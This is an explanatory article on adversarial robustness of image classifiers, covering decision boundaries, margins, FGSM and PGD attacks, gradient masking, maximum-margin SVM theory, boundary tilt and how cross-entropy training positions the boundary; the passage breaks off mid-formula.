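# Midpoint decision boundaries and adversarial robustness

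## What are a decision boundary, a margin and an adversarial perturbation?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assignment changes. In *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a robust boundary "should be kept in the middle of samples from different classes", because that position maximises the margins on both sides. They argue that cross-entropy, the usual training objective, does not reliably put the boundary there. They propose a family of replacements, the stationary-point (SP) losses, and give a proof that these do.

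The claim is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that was right before the change is now wrong. If the boundary runs close to an image, a small alteration can move the image across it, while a boundary in the middle of the gap seems to leave more room. A midpoint boundary passes through the point halfway between samples of two classes, so its definition must specify which samples and which space. The space matters because a network handles each image first as pixels and later as internal features, and the halfway point between two images in one form need not match the halfway point in the other.

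### From an input to a class

All layers of a neural network except the last turn the input x into a list of numbers u(x), its features. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

z_k = w_k · u(x) + b_k

Here w_k and b_k are numbers that the network learns for class k. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1:

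ξ_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. For an example whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log ξ_y. With two classes and logits of 2 (correct) and 0 (wrong), the correct class has probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With logits of 4 and 0, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so widening the gap between the logits always lowers it, even when the answer is already right.

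Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the prediction changes where the two largest logits tie. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, accordingly define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x for which the two scores are equal. (With more than two classes, only the stretch of that set where i and j outscore all the others affects the prediction.) Putting the formula for the logits into this definition gives

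(w_i − w_j) · u(x) + (b_i − b_j) = 0

This boundary is a hyperplane, or flat surface, in feature space, but it can bend and fold in pixel space because many nonlinear layers compute u(x).

### Distance to a flat boundary

Take the simplest case: two classes, no hidden layers, and a single score w·x + b that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The distance from a point x to the boundary is then

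|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. The vector w stands perpendicular to the boundary. A move of length t straight along it changes the score by t‖w‖, and no other direction changes the score faster, so the score can reach zero only after a move of |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). A sample of the other class at (−1.8, −2.4) would be the same distance from the boundary on the other side, so the boundary would be a midpoint boundary for that pair.

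Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 200 and makes the classifier far more confident, but the boundary doesn't move and the distance is still 4. A large score gap is therefore not evidence that the boundary is far away.

The distance also depends on how one measures length. If the length of a move is the largest change to any single coordinate, the shortest move to the boundary changes both coordinates by the same amount. The distance is then the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 20/7, or about 2.86. Elsayed and colleagues give the general rule, which pairs each way of measuring the move with a way of measuring the weights.

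### Three quantities called "margin"

Mouton (2024) notes in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that researchers use "margin", often confusingly, for gaps between output scores, distances between inputs and distances between hidden representations.

The input margin is the smallest change to an input, in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class. If an image's input margin is 0.1, no adversarial perturbation shorter than 0.1 can change its predicted class. Computing the margin exactly for a deep network takes too long to be practical, so Elsayed and colleagues approximate it by treating the network as linear near the input. They divide the gap between two class scores by the size of the gap's gradient. This approximation is exact for a linear classifier but may be poor where the decision boundary curves.

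The feature margin is the distance from u(x), the output of the penultimate layer, to the decision boundary in the space of those outputs. The boundary between classes i and j is flat in this space, so the formula above applies with w_i − w_j in place of w. The formula does not measure how far an attacker must move the pixels to move the features that far. For example, if the earlier layers multiplied every input by 10, an input margin of 0.1 would become a feature margin of 1.

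The parameter-space margin comes from the theory of training. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Fully connected networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms, with L equal to the number of layers. Their margin is the smallest score gap on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ stands for all the weights together. Because of this division, scaling up all the weights does not increase the margin. The result is still not a distance between images. To get one, it is necessary to divide also by a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the score can change as the input moves, and this gives only a lower bound on the input margin. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge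 to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that the parameter-space margin and robustness can conflict.

The example above already keeps these numbers apart. Treat x as the only training sample and count b among the weights:

| Quantity | w = (3, 4), b = −5 | All weights ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 200 |
| Input margin, ordinary distance | 4 | 4 |
| Input margin, largest change to one coordinate | 2.86 | 2.86 |
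| Parameter-space margin | 2.83 | 2.83 |

A maximum-margin boundary maximizes its distance to the nearest training sample. This definition also requires a choice of space and norm for measuring distance.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is what the attacker adds to the input, and ε is the largest size the test allows. The L2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.

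Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses it alongside an L2 limit of 0.5.

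These two limits allow quite different attacks, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker working within that L2 limit can shift one colour value by 127 levels if the others stay unchanged.

A three per cent change to a single pixel is harmless, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such changes add up across many pixels. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the unfavourable direction changes the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 96m, whereas moving a typical single input changes it by only 0.03m.

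### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker, who knows the network's weights, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the loss grow. The attacker keeps only the signs and takes one step of the full permitted size:

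x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

In the example above, both signs are negative. With ε = 2.8, the score is still 0.4. With ε = 3, the point (3, 4) moves to (0, 1), where the score is −1, and the label flips. FGSM is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear classifier, so the label flips at ε = 2.86, the value given by the distance formula. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

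Where the boundary curves, one straight step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start at the input, or at a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the predicted class changes or the allotted steps run out.

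Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. The number of steps needed varies widely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at ε = 4/255. Some images take thousands of steps, and the usual advice is to allow at least 1,000.

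Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. The network's robustness depends on the quality of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained against single-step FGSM at a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

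### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An image is robust at ε if the classifier labels it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the label, meaning that its input margin exceeds ε. The true robust accuracy is the share of test images that are robust at ε. Computing it requires ruling out every perturbation in the permitted region. Croce and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in the worst case.

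So researchers attack the model instead, and report robust accuracy as the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, because it produces an adversarial example that can be checked. A failed attack shows only that this search, from this starting point and with this number of steps, found nothing. Attacks can miss non-robust images but never succeed on robust ones, so the reported figure is either exact or too high. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though it is often loose.

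Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against different attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

An attack can also fail when adversarial examples exist nearby but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. This is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions one cause, a saturated softmax. In the linear example, at a score of 20, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is w times a factor of about two billionths, but its signs are intact and FGSM succeeds. With all weights ten times larger, that factor falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM then returns the input unchanged,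 as does PGD if it starts from the input itself. An evaluator who relied on these results would call the point robust at ε = 3, although the boundary is still 2.86 away.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the specific defence being tested. Here, replacing the cross-entropy loss with the raw score, whose gradient does not vanish, is enough to move the point across the boundary as before. Real defences take more work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For the defence that Zhang and colleagues studied, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to 11% under an adaptive attack.

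Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list several signs of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or an attack with no size limit still fails on some images, which should be impossible. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) built automatic checks for six kinds of attack failure, but they caution that a stronger attack may still succeed even when an evaluation passes all six.

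## When is the boundary halfway between two classes the hardest to cross?

The distance between samples of different classes gives an upper bound on the robustness of every classifier, whereas an attack gives an upper bound only for the classifier it targets. In the simplest cases, a boundary at the midpoint reaches the distance-based bound.

### The half-distance bound

Take two samples of different classes, x and x′, a distance D apart, and any classifier that labels both correctly. Call their input margins r and r′, and suppose that r + r′ is greater than D. Some point on the straight line between the samples then lies less than r from x and less than r′ from x′. No change shorter than r alters the predicted class of x, so this point has the same predicted class as x. By the same reasoning it has the predicted class of x′. It can't have both, so the supposition is false and

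r + r′ ≤ D

The smaller of the two margins is therefore at most D/2, and one margin can exceed D/2 only if the other is less than D/2. The proof assumes only that the classifier gives each input one label, so it applies to deep networks as well as linear classifiers. It holds in any norm, as long as the same norm is used for D and the margins. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this limit with a ball that grows around each sample until it collides with the ball around a sample from another class.

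In one dimension, the midpoint reaches the bound. With one sample from each class, at 0 and 1, a threshold at t gives margins of t and 1 − t, and the smaller of these is largest at t = 0.5. With more samples, the best threshold is halfway between the closest two samples from opposite classes. Suppose one class has samples at −5 and −1 and the other at 1 and 2. A threshold at 0, halfway between −1 and 1, gives every sample a margin of at least 1. A threshold at −0.75, halfway between the class averages, gives the sample at −1 a margin of only 0.25.

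For two samples an L2 distance D apart, in any number of dimensions, the flat boundary that bisects the line between them at a right angle gives each sample a margin of D/2. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) uses this boundary to show that a classifier can be robust without being smooth. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so dividing by that constant gives no useful lower bound on the margin, even though the true margins are as large as they can be.

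### The best flat boundary for many samples

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) extends this to a whole training set. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, define the optimal hyperplane as the one that separates the two classes with the largest margin. With labels y_i of +1 and −1, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² over w and b, subject to y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every sample i

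The constraints require every sample to be on the correct side of the boundary, with a score whose absolute value is at least 1. The number 1 only fixes the scale of w and b. A sample with a score of exactly 1 or −1 is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints give the largest margin, and this solution is unique.

For the samples (3, 4) and (−1.8, −2.4), the solution is w = (0.15, 0.2) and b = −0.25. These are the weights (3, 4) and bias −5 from the earlier example, divided by 20. The scores are 1 and −1 and the length of w is 0.25, so both margins are 4, half the distance of 8 between the samples.

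The samples that meet the constraint exactly are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Since scores of 1 and −1 average to 0, the boundary passes through the midpoint of every pair of support vectors from opposite classes. But its margin doesn't always reach the half-distance bound. For example, if one class has samples at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other has one at (1, 0), the SVM boundary is the vertical line through the origin, with a margin of 1 for all three samples. The closest opposite samples are √5 apart, so the bound is about 1.12, which no straight boundary can reach.

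Cortes and Vapnik wanted accuracy on new inputs, not resistance to attack. They report that the expected error rate is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training samples, a ratio as low as 0.03 in some practical problems. They also apply a fixed nonlinear mapping to the inputs first and look for the hyperplane among the resulting features. The SVM then maximises a distance between features, not pixels. (On linearly separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns a linear classifier towards the same hyperplane.)

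### The nearest-neighbour boundary

A curved boundary can do better than the SVM in the three-sample example. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training sample. Suppose a training sample x is a distance D from the nearest sample of another class. A perturbation shorter than D/2 leaves the input less than D/2 from x and, by the triangle inequality, more than D/2 from every sample of another class. Its nearest neighbour therefore has the right label, so the margin of x is at least D/2. In the example, all three samples have margins of at least 1.12.

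For the closest pair of training samples from opposite classes, this guarantee equals the half-distance bound. No classifier that labels all the training samples correctly can therefore have a larger minimum margin than the nearest-neighbour classifier, so the nearest-neighbour boundary is a maximum-margin boundary when curved boundaries are allowed. In the L2 norm, this boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two samples and perpendicular to the line joining them.

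The guarantee is weaker for new inputs than for training samples. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) considers an input at distance d from the nearest training sample of its own class and d + g from the nearest sample of any other class. A perturbation of length s changes each distance by at most s, so it closes the gap g by at most 2s, and the classifier is robust to perturbations shorter than g/2. For a training sample, d = 0, so g is the full distance to the nearest sample of another class. A new input far from its own class may get little or no protection, however far apart the classes are.

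Robustness on new inputs depends on how densely the training samples cover each class. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) treats the classes as continuous curved surfaces instead of finite sets of samples. Its ideal boundary, the "decision axis", is the set of points equally close to two or more classes and no closer to any other. For two concentric spheres in the L2 norm, the decision axis is the sphere with the average radius.

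Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, then ask how many samples a learner needs. If R is the smallest distance from any class to the decision axis, a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels everything within ε of the classes when every point of each class has a training sample of that class within 2(R − ε). For two classes that are 2 apart, R = 1, so with ε = 0.5 each point needs a sample within 1. An attacked input is then at most 1.5 from a sample of its own class and at least 1.5 from every sample of the other.

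The same paper models adversarial training as a learner that guarantees correct labels only inside balls of radius R around the training samples. This learner needs samples within R − ε, half the spacing that the nearest-neighbour classifier needs. For two parallel flat classes of dimension k, it needs more samples than the nearest-neighbour classifier by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2). An adversarially trained network may also be correct outside the balls, so the result covers only what training on balls guarantees.

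These guarantees assume that each input's label is certain. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is inherently non-robust where the label is uncertain.

### A boundary can pass through the midpoint at a bad angle

One sample is at (−1, 0), the other is at (1, 0), and the boundary is a line through the origin. The boundary's tilt, θ, is the angle between its normal and the segment joining the samples. The normal is (cos θ, sin θ), so by the distance formula each sample has a margin of cos θ.

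| Tilt θ | Margin of each sample |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.50 |
| 84° | 0.10 |
| 89° | 0.02 |

All these lines pass through the midpoint, label both samples correctly and give the two classes equal margins. At 84° the nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10). An attacker reaches it by moving the sample almost entirely along the second coordinate, on which the two samples don't differ.

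The problem is worse in high dimensions, because a boundary that has to pass through the midpoint can still face in any direction. For CIFAR-10 images, a flat boundary through the midpoint has an average margin of about 1.4% of the maximum if its normal is chosen at random.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that tilt is what makes classifiers vulnerable. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an input with the average image of each class. Its boundary cuts the line between the two averages in half at a right angle. To measure how vulnerable another flat boundary is, they reflect the average image i of one class through it, giving the mirror image m, and compare m with the average image j of the other class:

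strength = arctan( ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ )

When the boundary has no tilt and passes through the midpoint of the averages, m coincides with j and the strength is 0. If m lies very close to i, a tiny change to the average image reverses the score, and the strength approaches 90°. For any flat boundary through the midpoint, the strength equals the tilt.

A classifier can be strongly tilted and still accurate, because images vary much less in some directions than in others, and tilting the boundary along a low-variance direction changes few labels. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages differ only in the first direction and the boundary passes halfway between them, the same turn cuts each average's distance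 from the boundary by about 84%, while test accuracy barely changes.

Tanay and Griffin's experiments show the tilt in practice. In one, the images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right, depending on the class. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class finds the nearest-centroid boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained two SVMs. The first had a soft margin, which lets some samples violate the margin constraint for a penalty, and its tilt was about 3°. The second had a hard margin, so it had to separate even the noise images, and its tilt was about 87°.

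The hard-margin boundary still maximised its distance to the nearest image, by definition, but the typical image was now very close to it. A few corrupted samples can therefore make a maximum-margin boundary a poor defence for nearly all the other samples.

The second experiment separated handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. As the penalty for violations rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10, the tilt grew from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty of 10⁻², so some tilt improves accuracy and the rest comes from overfitting.

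A soft-margin SVM trained on pixels rescaled to equal variance had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86°, measured in the original pixel space. With PCA whitening, another standard rescaling, the error was 1.5% and the tilt was practically 90°, and the adversarial examples were only about 10⁻¹⁸ away from the originals. Both SVMs were trained for a large margin in the rescaled space, which gave no protection in pixel space.

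All of this evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that a nonlinear version of tilting explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions.

### The best direction depends on the norm

The rule that less tilt means a larger margin holds only for L2 distance. For any other norm, the distance formula uses the dual norm of w instead of the length ‖w‖. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest value of |w·v| over all v whose length, measured in the original norm, is at most 1. For L-infinity, this is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the earlier example.

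Put one sample at (1, 0.5) and the other at (−1, −0.5), and compare two lines through their midpoint:

| Normal | Tilt | L2 margin | L-infinity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0° | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0) | 27° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the distance between the samples | – | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The untilted line reaches the half-distance bound in L2 but not in L-infinity. The reverse is true for the line tilted by 27°. An L-infinity attacker can change both coordinates by the full amount without making the perturbation larger, so a line that ignores the second coordinate, where the samples differ less, is harder to cross.

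The ordinary SVM is optimal only against L2 attacks, but it is easy to adapt to other norms. *Bridging the Gap* restates the known result that the linear classifier most robust to attacks in a given norm is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm under the same constraints. Against L-infinity attacks, one therefore minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead of ‖w‖².

The conflict can be much larger with curved classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove that the best L-infinity boundary between two concentric spheres gets closer to the inner sphere as the dimension grows. For radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, their formula gives a boundary within about 0.10 of the inner sphere in L2 distance. The best L2 boundary stays 1 away from both spheres, so in general no boundary is optimal in every norm.

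Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to explain why an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks. The researchers who ran those attacks blamed overfitting to one norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the classifier "performed exactly as intended". The theorem makes this plausible, though it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy on real digits comes from geometry.

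### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

If images of different classes were closer together than twice the attack size, the half-distance bound would rule out a robust classifier. To check whether this happens in four datasets, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest training image of a different class. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine classes. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's numbers.

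| Dataset | Attack size ε | Smallest separation | Half the separation | Half the separation ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in some colour value. A midpoint boundary could therefore leave both images a margin of 27 levels, while the attack changes each colour value by at most 8. In all four datasets, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was slightly larger than the smallest distance between two training images of different classes.

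The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and including both copies would make the smallest separation zero. A minimum over a whole dataset can therefore depend on one bad label. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) also note in *It Is All About Data* that researchers have no standard way of measuring separation.

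Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations up to size r. The classifier assigns an input to the closest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest possible input. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become closer than the right one.

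This is the nearest-neighbour argument applied to whole classes instead of training samples. The theorem therefore requires the classes themselves to be separated, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that closer pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets.

To show that ordinary networks can represent such classifiers, some were trained with access to the test images. Their accuracy on those images under attack was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. These figures are upper bounds, but they make it unlikely that the network architecture is the limit.

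When trained without the test images, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 kept about 93% accuracy on training images under a 10-step PGD attack, but 44% on test images. The boundary was far enough from most of the training images to withstand the attack, but not from most of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped one related method reach 52%.

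The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of its smaller adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to the inputs and applying a smoothing filter raised this to 67%, or 62% when the attack accounted for the randomness.

A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and a learner can always reach 100% ordinary accuracy. But every learner averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Several robust features determine the label through a rule the learner doesn't know. Another coordinate also reveals the label, but a small perturbation can flip that coordinate. These tasks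 are artificial, and images may well follow a rule that is easier to learn.

For linear classifiers, robust error depends on how far the margin between the classes exceeds the attack size, r. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) first considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of at least r. With n samples in d dimensions, the SVM's ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/n. But for any learning algorithm, there are such tasks on which the robust error is at least of order d/n, because finding the boundary's exact position takes many samples near the margin. If the margin is r + γ, there is an algorithm whose robust error falls as 1/(γ²n), whatever the dimension. Three of the four datasets above have separations well over twice the usual attack size, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether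 a flat boundary could achieve those margins.

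## Where does ordinary cross-entropy training put the boundary?

Even when a robust boundary exists, training may not find it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, because a network can keep lowering this loss by making its predictions more confident, without moving the boundary.

### Many boundaries have a loss close to zero

Their Theorem 1 starts from a network that classifies every training sample correctly. It states that there is always another set of weights that also classifies every sample correctly and has a lower cross-entropy loss. The proof constructs these weights in two steps:

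1. Shift the boundary. No training sample lies exactly on it, so the whole boundary can move a small distance δ in any direction e without passing a sample. Replacing f(x) with f(x − δe) does this, and a change to the biases in the first layer is enough to produce the shift.
2. Scale the last layer. As in the earlier example with tenfold weights, multiplying its weights and biases by a constant leaves the boundary where it is. A large enough constant brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

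In a one-dimensional example, one sample is at −1 and the other is at 1. The score is a(x − c), where c is the position of the boundary and a is the steepness of the score.

| Boundary c | Steepness a | Smaller margin | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.00009 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The second classifier has a far lower loss than the first, although its boundary almost touches a sample. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a boundary is central. But the classifiers in the last two rows are equally steep, and the one with the midpoint boundary has a much lower loss. The theorem doesn't cover that comparison. It also doesn't show which of the many low-loss boundaries gradient descent will reach, because the proof never uses a gradient-based method, although the theorem's statement mentions one.

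Gao and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on two classes of points arranged along line segments, with a gap of 1.8 between them. The cross-entropy boundary separated the classes without maximising the margins. As training went on, the band of low confidence around the boundary narrowed and some of the last layer's weights kept growing. They conclude that cross-entropy sharpens the network instead of moving the boundary.

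### Gradient descent favours the maximum-margin direction

For linear classifiers, sharpening and moving are not alternatives. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study a classifier with score w·x and no bias term, on two classes that some hyperplane through the origin separates. Gradient descent with a small fixed step minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score multiplied by the label. This is cross-entropy for two classes. They prove that after t steps

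w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin SVM without a bias, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since log t grows without limit, the remainder becomes negligible in comparison, and the direction of w tends to that of ŵ. The starting weights and the step size don't affect the limit.

This happens because, when s is large, both the loss and a sample's influence on the weights are close to e^(−s). Suppose two samples have scores of 1 and 2. The first has about 2.3 times as much influence as the second. After the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first has 22,000 times as much influence. The samples nearest the boundary end up with almost all the influence, so w becomes a positive combination of those samples, each multiplied by its label, which is the condition that characterises the SVM solution. The growth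 of the weights therefore singles out the support vectors, although Gao and colleagues treat it as a way of avoiding a better boundary.

The boundary moves very slowly. Each further unit of score takes about e times as many steps as the one before, so the weights grow like log t. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks like 1/log t, and on some datasets it shrinks no faster. At that rate, halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. A network may therefore be far from its limit when training stops, so the off-centre boundary that Gao and colleagues describe is compatible with the theorem.

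Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 while the norm of the last layer only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The theorem covers the last layer of a network only if its input features stop changing and are linearly separable, so this result is an observation rather than an application of the theorem. With more than two classes, the limit for a linear classifier is a multi-class SVM, which finds the smallest weights that put each example's correct-class score at least 1 above its other class scores.

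The limit also depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent doesn't generally reach the maximum-margin direction when the loss has a heavier tail, such as one that falls as a power of the score.

Adam is a popular optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that it tends towards the classifier with the largest score gap relative to its largest single weight. By the dual-norm rule, that classifier's boundary maximises the L1 distance to the nearest sample (the sum of the sizes of the changes to all coordinates) rather than the L2 distance.

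That result leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that with a small positive constant, Adam first comes close to the L1 boundary and only much later turns towards the L2 one. The number of steps before the turn grows as a power of one over the constant, or exponentially if the step size shrinks like 1/t. The widely used software library PyTorch sets the constant to 10⁻⁸ by default, so training may well end before the turn.

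### The bias term can shift or tilt the boundary

Most classifiers have a bias term b. The usual way to include it is to append a 1 to every input and treat b as one more weight. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues then applies to the extended inputs, so gradient descent tends to the classifier that minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the SVM's constraints. As they point out, this is not the SVM, which minimises ‖w‖² alone.

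Counting the bias in the norm can move the boundary off the midpoint. Suppose one class has a single sample at 1 and the other has one at −5. A boundary at the midpoint, −2, has a margin of 3 on both sides. Gradient descent instead converges to w = b = ½, which puts the boundary at −1 and gives margins of 2 and 4. The SVM solution, w = ⅓ and b = ⅔, has a smaller w but a larger w² + b² (0.56 instead of 0.50). If both samples move two units to the right, to 3 and −3, gradient descent converges to the midpoint. The boundary's position relative to the data therefore depends on where the origin is.

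In higher dimensions, the bias can also tilt the boundary. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, consider data that don't vary in some directions. In their Theorem 1, r_1, r_2 and so on are perpendicular unit vectors, and every sample of both classes has the same coordinate Δ_k along r_k. Let w and B be the weights and bias that cross-entropy training tends to, scaled so that the smallest difference in w·x between samples of opposite classes is 2. Let γ be the SVM's margin. Then

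margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k²)

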